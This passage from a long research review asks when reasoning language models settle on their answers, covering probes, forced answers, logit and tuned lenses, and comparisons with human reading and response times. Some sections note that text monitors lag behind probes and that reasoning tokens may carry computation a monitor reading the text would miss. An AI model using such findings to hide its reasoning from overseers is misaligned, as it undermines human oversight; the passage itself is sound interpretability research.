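|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | .417 | .505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | .012 | .010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | .435 | .334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | .227 | .185 |

The gap almost disappears on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1 but falls by only about half for GPT-OSS-120B. The GPT-OSS figures are less certain because that model wrote fewer steps.

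The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question and not to predict an answer until the text gave a clear sign, so a monitor with looser instructions might have found the answer sooner. The measure also misses any constant lead: if the probe is always 20 points ahead of the monitor, the slopes are equal and the gap is zero, even though the text still lags behind.

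### Whether this is the split between fluent and labored success

A forced answer at the start of the trace resembles the first answer in the two-response method. By that measure, a correct answer to the "New World Order" question would be a fluent success, even though the trace looks labored. Forced answers therefore show better than trace length what a model can do immediately.

The comparison between benchmarks doesn't show what makes an answer available early. MMLU questions are easier than GPQA questions, depend more on recall, and cover different subjects, and any of these differences could explain the result. A test could separate recall from difficulty by including hard questions about obscure facts and easy questions that take several steps. If recall matters, the model's correct answers to the obscure questions should be readable early, but if only difficulty matters, they should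 be readable late.

The probe may also have been worse at detecting the models' answers on GPQA. Boppana and colleagues trained it on MMLU, and its average accuracy on GPQA was 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS-120B. But forced answers showed the same contrast between the benchmarks, so this is probably not the main explanation.

Comparing models on the same questions removes differences between benchmarks. On MMLU, a probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers early in the trace. For its smallest distilled version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. This fits the idea that an answer is available early when a question is easy for the model. But the larger model has also stored more facts, so the comparison doesn't separate difficulty from recall.

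On MMLU, the probe assigned at least 90% confidence to DeepSeek-R1's final answer throughout 215 of 522 traces. This doesn't divide the traces into two natural groups, because the researchers chose the 90% threshold and the remaining traces included many kinds of change. In one trace, on a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on the older Python 2 rose to 90%. The probe switched answers when the model mentioned the difference between the versions.

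### Stopping early and changing course

If the rest of a trace is unnecessary, stopping early should not hurt accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was confident enough and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a confidence threshold of 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy. The paper's summary gives maximum savings of 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, presumably for other thresholds. By either set of figures, a substantial part of the writing was unnecessary even on GPQA, which has the harder questions.

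Traces often contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", which could signal real uncertainty or just be a style learned in training. The text monitor marked the steps where DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself, had a new insight or questioned its earlier reasoning. On MMLU, these made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 traces where confidence stayed high throughout and 4.5% in the rest. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

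Boppana and colleagues conclude that these changes of course reflect genuine uncertainty, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. Such steps were about half as common in traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, but they still occurred. Their timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's confidence as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "wait" sometimes came before the change in confidence. A "wait" therefore suggests that the model was less certain somewhere in the trace, but not that its answer was changing at that moment. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues more generally against reading such tokens as a record of thought.

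### A probe may be reading the next word

Just before a model writes "but consider option C", its activations must contain whatever it needs to write "C". If C is also the final answer, a probe could predict that answer by detecting the upcoming word, even if the model hasn't settled on an answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested for this confusion.

They used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, designed so that no surface feature indicated the right one. In each trace, they found the point just before the model first named a wrong candidate, if it had not already named the right one. They then trained two probes of the same kind on the activations at that point, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer.

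For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes were right 96.6% and 22.1% of the time. The levels expected from guessing differ slightly. Guessing the final answer would succeed 18.6% of the time on average. The next candidate named was always a wrong one at these points, so a probe that had learned only to exclude the right answer would already reach 23.4%. Han and colleagues subtract these levels and call the difference the emission gap:

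(.966 − .234) − (.221 − .186) = .732 − .035 = .697.

The published figure is .696 because it comes from unrounded numbers. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B was .575. In both models, the probes decoded the next candidate far better than the final answer.

The probe could read the final answer only when Qwen3.5-4B was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the model's conclusion, the probe identified it 18% of the time, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before the answer and 86% one token before.

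To test whether this probe was too weak to find a decision, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy from 22% to 32%, so the probe could detect that kind of information. The network may represent a decision in some other form, though.

In an exploratory experiment, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. The first result is largely expected, because the activations just before a name must help to produce it. The second result suggests that naming a candidate has little to do with choosing it, at least on these puzzles.

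However, Han and colleagues also found a counterexample, in a setting closer to the one Boppana and colleagues used. They gave Qwen3-8B questions from MMLU, let it write a reasoning trace, and used a probe that combined activations from all earlier tokens. They looked only at points where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. The probes beat their baselines by 23.0 percentage points for the next option and 62.8 points for the final answer, so the difference was

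.230 − .628 = −.398.

This reversal may arise partly because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace, while the next option keeps changing and is harder to predict. But the probe could also predict the final answer before the trace had mentioned any option, scoring 40 points above the baseline. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12%, so it was following the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

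The two settings differ in the model, the task, the points examined and the type of probe, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to separate them, but the probes for the next candidate didn't train properly on the puzzles.

Their objection shows that a probe can detect an upcoming word rather than a decision. It doesn't show that this happened in the work by Boppana and colleagues, and the Qwen3-8B result suggests that it may not have. This problem affects forced answers less, because the model has to answer instead of continuing its sentence. But an answer found by either method may still change later.

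### Whether changing the trace changes the answer

If a trace helps a model reach its answer, replacing the trace with other text should lower accuracy. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested five open models on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. They forced an answer after each tenth of the trace, then repeated this with other text of the same length. Compared with no trace at all, the full-length texts changed accuracy by these amounts, depending on the model and benchmark:

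| Text the model received | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |

Most of the benefit therefore came from having content about the particular question in a sensible order. Extra length or the general style of reasoning was not enough. However, a full trace often includes its conclusion, so part of the gain may come from the model copying it. Accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace, which fits either explanation.

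More reasoning didn't always help. On GPQA, 7% to 11% of answers were right with no trace but wrong with the full trace. Forced answers can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. Qwen3-8B often put its answer inside a special formatting command near the end of the trace, which pushed the forced answer toward option A and lowered accuracy at the last step.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. Confidence in the forced answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In traces by GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. If ten traces each jump from chance to certainty at a different point, their average still rises gradually. The smooth GPQA curves for DeepSeek-R1 therefore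 don't show that its confidence grew gradually on each question.

The position of the jump depended mostly on the model and less on the benchmark. Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' finding that difficulty matters, but Scalena and colleagues left out problems that a model could solve without a reasoning trace. On those problems the answer would be available from the start, so leaving them out would make difficulty look less important.

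To test whether the text after the boundary matters, researchers altered numbers in traces that GPT-OSS-20B had written for competition mathematics problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the model still gave its original answer 95% of the time. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers there, the model gave its original answer 61% of the time. Changing half the numbers lowered these rates to 72% and 27%, respectively.

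Changing half the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues go too far in concluding that the later text has little or no influence. Their comparison of the earlier and later text is also uneven. When they altered the later text, the model could still use the correct working before the boundary, but when they altered the earlier text, they removed everything after it. The later text seems to be mostly redundant, but the model still uses it.

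### Answers that exist before the trace

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for signs of a model's answer before it wrote the first word of its reasoning. They gave yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism, to five small models that follow instructions but have no special training in reasoning.

Given one anachronism question that a model would answer yes and one that it would answer no, a probe could tell which was which at least 98% of the time. On logic puzzles, where written steps generally helped most, it succeeded only 69% to 88% of the time. The probe could succeed on the anachronism questions even if the model hasn't chosen an answer. If a sentence about Iwo Jima mentions an iPhone, the activations may represent only that something is impossible, which is enough to predict the answer. Cox and colleagues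 think the probes pick up general concepts of this kind.

They then tried to change the answers by changing the activations. They calculated the average difference between activations before a yes and before a no, and added a multiple of it at every token the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than a random change of the same size did. In some of the new traces, the model invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it gave correct reasons but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

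The model seems to have chosen its answer before writing its reasons. But the researchers also changed the activations at the tokens where the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly. In the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, the change had almost no more effect than a random one, even on anachronisms, where the probe could still predict the answer well. Training in reasoning may make a model's final answer depend more on its written reasoning.

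Another experiment by Cox and colleagues shows that a model can have an answer early, before it has settled on it. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the models usually kept their answers, with 20% or less changing in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they rewrote the reasoning to imply the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of the answers to anachronism questions changed.

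Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic word problems. The model was right 84.6% of the time when it wrote out steps and 8.7% when it answered directly. The researchers copied the activations at one token and layer of a written solution into the direct-answer run. For 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all those that the written solution had gotten wrong, at least one such replacement led to the correct answer.

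That doesn't mean the model had found nearly every answer. The researchers tried every token in the solution at half the layers, or about 1,600 attempts for a 100-token solution. With that many attempts, even a 1% chance of success on each would almost guarantee one success. When they replaced the activations behind successful attempts with random ones of the same size, 21% still worked.

Many successful activation replacements made the model write out a new solution, so they may have switched it to working step by step rather than given it an answer. This would explain why activations from the first quarter of a solution worked more often than those from the last quarter (34% against 22%), even though the last quarter is closer to the answer. The experiment shows that activations from a reasoning trace can help a model solve a problem, but not that the model had already settled on the solution.

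### Traces that help without being valid

In all of these experiments, the models had learned from text in which the reasoning usually concerns the problem at hand. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on text whose reasoning was unrelated to the problem. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search algorithm explored each maze, and its written record of the cells it considered served as the reasoning trace.

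A network trained on mazes paired with their own traces solved 79.9% of new mazes of the same type. Another, trained on the same mazes but with each trace taken from a different maze, solved 83.3%, though it never wrote a valid trace for a maze it solved. A network trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%. On a less familiar type of maze, networks that used a different training set solved 95.4% after training on mismatched traces and 62.1% after training on correct ones.

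These results are compatible with those of Ballon and colleagues, who found that a trace from another question was useless or harmful. Their models had learned to use relevant text and were given the wrong trace only during the test. The maze network was trained on mismatched traces throughout, so it could learn to solve mazes without relying on their content. Accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues mismatched a small share of the traces, but recovered as the share approached 100%. They infer that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct.

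It isn't clear what the mismatched traces contribute. They may help because each extra token gives the network another forward pass in which to work on the maze. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next, and that their role in the computation can differ from their meaning in English. If so, a monitor that reads the text could miss an answer that the tokens help the network compute.

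The maze networks had about 380 million parameters and learned only one kind of puzzle, but a larger pretrained model gave mostly similar results after further training on such traces. The study shows that a trace can help even if it makes no sense as an argument. It gives no reason to think that DeepSeek-R1's traces are meaningless, and Ballon and colleagues' results suggest that the wording matters in ordinary reasoning models.

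### What would count as a settled answer

An answer can reasonably be called settled at some point in a trace if the model would almost always end with it when continuing from there. An answer that is readable in the model's activations may not be settled, because the model might give a different one if it stopped there, or might change its answer with further reasoning.

The most direct way to test whether a model has settled on its answer is to let it continue from the same point many times, choosing its tokens partly at random. If 20 out of 20 continuations end with answer B, the chance of a different ending could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With 100 out of 100, the limit falls to 3%. Boppana and colleagues note that resampling can require too much computation for very large models and long traces, which is one reason to use probes and forced answers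 instead.

Those methods take less compute than free continuation but can disagree with it, because a forced answer interrupts reasoning that might have corrected a mistake. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong forced answer and gave them to another, usually stronger model. On GPQA, with the first fifth of the trace, the second model was right 21% to 34% of the time if it had to answer at once, and 43% to 68% if it could continue. With four fifths of the trace, the ranges were 16% to 25% and 26% to 50%. The original models might have recovered less often, but further reasoning can clearly correct some wrong forced answers.

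A forced answer is better evidence that the model has settled if it stays the same, with high confidence, at every later point in the trace. Researchers who use a probe should also train a second one to predict the next option named, as Han and colleagues did, and check points where the two predictions differ. To test whether the activations affect the answer, they could alter them while the model reasons, but not while it writes its answer, and see whether the answer changes.

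A model can settle on an answer and still change it when the text is altered, just as people abandon a firm answer when given a convincing argument against it. The models Cox and colleagues tested may have settled on their anachronism answers in their own reasoning, even though false reasons later overturned those answers.

The probe's steady confidence on the "New World Order" question suggests that the model had settled on its answer before the trace began. Repeated continuations could confirm this, but they would not show whether the model had recalled a definition or compared the four options within its forward passes.

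## Competing answers across the layers of a network

If several answers compete within one forward pass, the competition may be visible in the model's layers. A tempting wrong answer could score highest partway through the network before the correct one overtakes it. Researchers look for this by estimating what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer.

### Reading a prediction from each layer

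At each token, a network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the network multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step early:

*p* = softmax(*W* × norm(*h*))

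Here *h* is the list after some layer, norm rescales it, *W* is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is the model's actual prediction when *h* comes from the last layer, and an estimate of what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers when *h* comes from an earlier one.

Easy and hard predictions go through the same number of layers, but the leading candidate can stop changing early. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives examples from a 12-layer model. After "Abraham", the word "Lincoln" leads from the first layer. In another sentence, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at the eleventh layer, and in one about the speed of light, "second" takes the lead only at the last. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar range in two 32-layer models. On average, words like "the" first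 took the lead around layer 5, and nouns and verbs at about layer 20.

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the format that the last layer uses, which is often wrong for early layers. The tuned lens, which Gupta and colleagues used, adds a correction for each layer, trained to bring the readout closer to the final prediction. A third method, the Jacobian lens from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates how a small change at a given layer would affect what the model writes, averaged over many texts. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found that the Jacobian lens shows answers a layer or two earlier than the logit lens, so the layer at which an answer seems to settle depends partly on which lens is used.

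### Change of mind and time to decision

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used the logit lens to compare a correct answer with a tempting wrong one. Asked for the capital of Illinois, for example, a model might favor Chicago over Springfield. At each layer, they calculated the log-odds

*d* = ln *P*(correct) − ln *P*(tempting),

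which is negative when the tempting answer leads. Suppose a six-layer network gives these values:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds *d* | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The first measure, change of mind, is the strongest passing preference for the tempting answer. If *m* is the lowest value of *d* at any layer, change of mind is 0 when *m* is zero or positive. Otherwise it is

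min(0, final *d*) − *m* = min(0, 1.6) − (−2.0) = 2.0.

At layer 3, then, the tempting answer was e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the correct one.

Time to decision is the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, here layer 5. If the correct answer never gains a lasting lead, time to decision equals the number of layers. This definition follows the paper's text, which describes when the model "begins consistently preferring" the correct answer. The printed formula instead takes a maximum, which would give the last layer whenever the model ends up right.

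Neither measure requires the model to succeed. If the last three values were −1.2, −0.8 and −0.5 instead, the tempting answer would lead throughout, but change of mind would still be −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, and time to decision would be 6. A high average can therefore come from failures as well as from labored successes.

### Lure and control items in 18 models

Hu and colleagues tested 18 language models from six families, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. These were base models, which have learned to continue text but have no further training to follow instructions or write reasoning traces. Each kind of question had lure items and control items:

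| Kind of question | Lure items | Control items |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 42, such as Illinois (Springfield or Chicago) | 20, such as France (Paris or Marseille) |
| Animals | 6, such as whale (mammal or fish) | 13, such as salmon (fish or mammal) |
| Gender cues | 40, such as a carpenter who is somebody's grandmother (woman or man) | 40, such as a carpenter who is somebody's grandfather (man or woman) |
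| Syllogisms | 48 in which logic and belief conflict | 144 in which they agree or the words are made up |

The syllogisms came from Lampinen and colleagues. The models answered the questions about capitals twice, once by continuing "The capital of Illinois is" and once after a sentence that named both cities.

Both measures were higher for lure items in the capitals and animals tasks. In the syllogism and gender-cue tasks, the correct answer generally took longer to settle for lure items, but change of mind was no higher. The strongest evidence for a temporary wrong answer therefore comes from factual questions, although syllogisms are closer to what psychologists usually mean by reasoning.

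Word frequency could explain part of this pattern. "Chicago" is probably more common in the training text than "Springfield", and "fish" more common than "mammal". In the control items about France and salmon, the more common word is the correct answer. If the earlier layers gave common words higher probability, they would produce a temporary error on the lure items without any competition between intuition and knowledge. The gender items control for this better, because both versions use the same professions and the same two answers, and these items showed no effect on change of mind.

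The pattern also depended on the size of the model. On the lure items about capitals, GPT-2, the smallest model, preferred the tempting but wrong city at every layer, and Llama-3.1 405B preferred the correct one. OLMo-2 13B preferred the tempting city in the middle layers and the correct one later. Mid-sized models tended to have the highest change-of-mind scores on control items as well as lure items, so part of their apparent response to lures may reflect how they build up predictions in general.

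### Predicting how people type and move the mouse

Hu and colleagues then tested whether measures taken across the layers could predict human behavior. They asked 56 people to type the capitals of the 42 lure items and recorded every keystroke, including backspaces. Another 41 people chose between the two cities. For animals, they used data from Kieslich and colleagues (2020), who had recorded the mouse movements of 108 people choosing between two categories at the top of a screen. A path that bends toward "fish" before it reaches "mammal" suggests that both answers attracted the person.

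A model's final probabilities contain some information about which items are hard, so the researchers began with a regression based on the final layer. It used the model's uncertainty, two measures of its confidence in the correct answer, and the log-odds between the two answers. They then added one measure taken across the layers and calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support the two regressions. In many cases the added measure improved the prediction. The same was true when the first regression used the middle layer instead of the last, so the improvement did not come only from using information from inside the network.

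Hu and colleagues note that many combinations of model, measure and behavior showed almost no relation. Larger models were better at predicting how people chose between cities and judged syllogisms, but worse at predicting how people sorted animals.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of responses suggests. The regression for animals could include 15 terms for the final layer, counting interactions, but there were only 19 animals. It allowed for differences between people but not for other differences between the animals. If people hesitate over one animal because its name is odd, that hesitation appears in the responses of all 108 people. A new measure that happens to be high for that animal will then seem well supported. The regressions for syllogisms avoided this problem by allowing for differences between items.

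A vision model gives a similar result for judgments about the shapes of objects. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports that, in averages over groups of trials, the layer at which the model solved a problem had a correlation of .796 with the time people took. When the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, the correlation was only .159, though still reliable. Most of the relation may therefore reflect the general difficulty of the problems.

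### Earlier layers and faster reading measures

People's reading also provides measures that occur at different speeds. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, compared four of them with the layers of 21 language models:

- **Gaze duration:** how long the eyes stay on a word the first time, typically about 200 milliseconds.
- **Self-paced reading time:** how long people take to press a button for the next word.
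- **N400:** an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.
- **Maze time:** how long people take to choose which of two words continues the sentence.

The researchers used each layer to calculate a word's surprisal, −log *P*(word | preceding text), which is high for unexpected words. They then measured how much surprisal improved predictions of the human data after accounting for word length, word frequency and the two preceding words.

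The clearest comparison uses one set of stories that people read in two ways. The table shows the improvement in log-likelihood, in thousandths of a unit, averaged over models (higher is better).

| Human measure | Readout | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading | Logit lens | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Self-paced reading | Tuned lens | 16.9 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
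| Maze | Logit lens | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| Maze | Tuned lens | 9.7 | 17.6 | 24.2 | 32.9 | 39.6 |

Early layers matched ordinary reading best, and late layers matched the slower Maze task. Across all the data sets, gaze durations tended to fit earlier layers and the N400 later ones. The researchers could not confirm the pattern for other measures, such as time spent rereading a word. In a test of 13 languages, the best layers for gaze duration were later than in the main results.

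The conclusion sometimes depends on the method used to read out the layers. In one set of N400 data, the first fifth of the layers fitted best under the logit lens (57.5), but the last fifth fitted best under the tuned lens (37.1). Seven of the 21 models are from the OPT family, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the logit lens failed entirely on OPT.

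Even where the match holds, the layers need not follow the order of events in a reader's mind. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles that of a simple model that uses only the previous word, while later layers use more context. People may rely on little context when they read quickly and on more when they must choose the next word. Early layers would then fit fast reading because both use little context, and the difference between the two tasks could be one of degree.

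Mamba, a different kind of network, has an internal quantity closer to time. It gives each word a step length that determines how much the network's memory changes. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) found that this step length helps predict human reading times even after accounting for surprisal from GPT-2. The step length varies continuously, so the finding doesn't particularly support the idea of two kinds of processing.

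### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen, Peng and colleagues used the logit lens to measure effort in reasoning models (*Think Deep, Not Just Long*, 2026). They compared the probabilities at each layer with those at the last layer. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. Chen and colleagues call a token deep-thinking if it settles only in the last 15% of layers. In a 36-layer network, that means layer 31 or later (0.85 × 36 = 30.6).

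In one answer by GPT-OSS-120B, words like "and" and "is" settled in early layers. Tokens that followed "+" or "=" settled in late layers, as did the answer, 13, when it first appeared. When the model repeated the 13, the number settled in earlier layers than before.

This definition of settling differs from time to decision, because a token counts as settled even if its probabilities move away again. If the distances over five layers were 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, the token would settle at layer 2, and the measure would miss the later change. The measure also doesn't compare a correct answer with a tempting one, so it can't show competition between them.

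Chen and colleagues tested eight variants of reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, with 25 responses to each question. For each model and benchmark, they sorted the responses into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens. The average correlation between this share and accuracy was .687. When they grouped the responses by length instead, the average correlation with accuracy was −.594. Correct answers therefore look more fluent than wrong ones when judged by length, but more labored when judged by their share of deep-thinking tokens.

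The two results can both be true because the share of deep-thinking tokens also depends on how many other tokens the response contains. A response with 200 deep-thinking tokens out of 1,000 has a share of 20%, while one with 300 out of 3,000 has a share of only 10%. Long failed traces may contain more filler that is easy to predict. Each correlation rests on only five averages, so the link for individual responses could be much weaker.

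In a more practical test, the researchers generated 48 responses to each question and kept the half with the largest share of deep-thinking tokens. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the most common answer in that half was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the most common answer among all 48. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is less than one problem. But the selected half also did about as well as the full set or better on the other benchmarks, with roughly half the computation.

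The researchers made this selection using only the first 50 tokens of each response, which worked about as well as using the whole text. A model can't get far into a competition problem in 50 tokens, so the measure may detect a promising way of starting rather than the effort the solution required.

### Two stages or gradual refinement

When a tempting answer leads in a network's middle layers and later loses, the pattern resembles the default-interventionist account of human reasoning. But deliberation is optional on that account, whereas a network runs its later layers on every item, even when the first answer was right. The later layers would be comparable to deliberation only if they did something different on lure items, and a change in the leading answer doesn't show that they do.

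A single process of gradual refinement could produce the same change, without any switch to another kind of processing. In the six-layer example, the log-odds start at −0.2 and then change by −1.3, −0.5, +1.5, +1.3 and +0.8, so the total ends up positive. Perhaps each layer adds whatever evidence is available at that point. Simple associations, such as that between Illinois and Chicago, may be available early, while the evidence for Springfield depends on information that the network assembles later.

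Gupta and colleagues describe such a process as guessing and then refining. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens was the top guess more than 75% of the time, although these tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced most of the early guesses. This supports the suspicion about common words in the capitals items, but the finding concerns words like "the" in the earliest layers, whereas Hu and colleagues' effect appeared in the middle layers.

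Gupta and colleagues also found two phases when models answered multiple-choice questions. The first half of the network ranked the valid options, such as A to D, highest, and the later layers chose among them. To test this, they took activations from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted them while the model answered a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion was in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in later layers. This is good evidence for two phases, but both occur on ordinary questions and neither corresponds to intuition. Some models also favored option A or "positive" in the middle layers by default. If that default is wrong, it will look like a tempting answer that the model later rejects.

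The method used to read answers from the layers could also create a temporary error. Gupta and colleagues found mostly common words in the early layers with the tuned lens, but mostly rare ones with the logit lens. Hu and colleagues got similar results with both lenses on the models for which a tuned lens was available. However, their detailed comparison covers how well the measures predict human behavior, so it is weaker evidence about whether the tempting answer was really ahead.

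Even a word that really does lead for a few layers may have no effect on the answer. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question Lindsey and colleagues had used with Claude. At the position where the model is about to answer, "Texas" leads at layer 25 and then gives way to "Austin". The model does not seem to use "Texas" there to find the capital. Across their tests of such questions, changing the state or country at this position did not redirect the answer, while changing it earlier, at the name of the city, did so in 92% to 98% of cases.

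Comparing the same prompts with and without an instruction gives better evidence that late layers can suppress an answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a 28-layer model was told to complete a text without using a particular word. The word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell on prompts where the model succeeded, but kept rising on prompts where it failed. Without the instruction, the probability followed almost the same path in both groups. The instruction therefore makes a difference in the last layers, although it could still be acting as one more piece of evidence added to a running total.

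The strongest evidence for a division within a forward pass comes from Anthropic's work with the Jacobian lens. At any moment, the lens finds a small set of concepts that the model is ready to put into words. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. This resembles the effect of a memory load on people, and the same objection applies, that simple inferences may use the same resource as complex ones but need less of it.

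### Models that reason before they answer

Hu and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and the closest work from 2026 addresses somewhat different questions. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a model that reasons without writing out its steps. It passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly. Because Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, researchers can read the answer it would give after each one, which removes most of the doubt about the readout.

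Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions and tracked its answers over 30 passes. When told that starfish are not fish and asked what they are, the model first favored "fish", then changed to "echinoderm". In 32% of cases, its answer stayed the same for at least three passes and later changed. The earlier answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. The model's probabilities took 54% more passes to stabilize when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

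This is the same pattern, in which the lure is favored at first and then overtaken. But the same four layers produced both the error and the correction, so the pattern doesn't require a separate mechanism for each. The reversals were also unreliable, since only 52% ended in the correct answer.

Two other studies compare activity in a model's layers with the text it writes. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that a reasoning model's activations changed more from layer to layer in correct responses than in wrong ones, mainly near the end of the text and at a few specific layers. A model without reasoning training showed little difference. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it, a chat model, to reason step by step. Before it had written any reasoning, the correct answer was already the leading word somewhere in the network for 89% to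 92% of recall questions and 39% to 63% of multi-step questions. On ordering puzzles, the answer appeared only when the model wrote its last steps.

For a reasoning model, the result will also depend on where in the text researchers measure. After a long trace, the model has often already written the answer, and the repeated 13 in Chen and colleagues' example suggests that the answer will then settle in early layers, however much work it took to find. Before the trace, the layers show only what the model can do in one forward pass. The model might also favor a tempting answer in its text for hundreds of tokens and then switch, without another answer overtaking it within any single pass. Probes that follow the answer over the whole trace could detect this switch, but change of mind and time to decision, measured at one token, would not show it.

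## Measurements that could separate two kinds of processing

Fast answers, short traces, early confidence and even a change in the leading answer across layers could all depend on a single quantity, such as how well a person or model knows the item. If accuracy rises with this quantity while time and effort fall, fast answers will differ from slow ones on every measure, even though the same process produced them all. The identification problem is that one process used in varying amounts can look like two. In Lyu and Bolt's simulation, for example, a single process produced what looked like separate fast and slow classes of answers.

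Response times are also hard to interpret in research on choices. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, argue that a faster choice need not be intuitive, because people also choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option. They were responding to researchers who took one kind of choice to be intuitive because people made it faster than another. In two datasets, neither kind of choice was systematically faster once they accounted for the strength of people's preferences.

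To get around the problem, researchers need a pattern that a single quantity could not produce.

### Where the curves cross

One such pattern appears in the whole distribution of response times. Suppose people answer an item either by recalling the answer or by calculating it. Let *f*₁(*t*) be the distribution of times for recall and *f*₂(*t*) the distribution for calculation. If a share *p* of the answers come from recall, the distribution of all the times is

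*g*(*t*) = *p* *f*₁(*t*) + (1 − *p*) *f*₂(*t*).

The curves for recall and calculation cross at some time *t*₀, where they have the same height. At that time,

*g*(*t*₀) = *p* *f*₁(*t*₀) + (1 − *p*) *f*₁(*t*₀) = *f*₁(*t*₀).

The share *p* has dropped out, so if several conditions mix the same two distributions in different shares, their curves must all cross at *t*₀.

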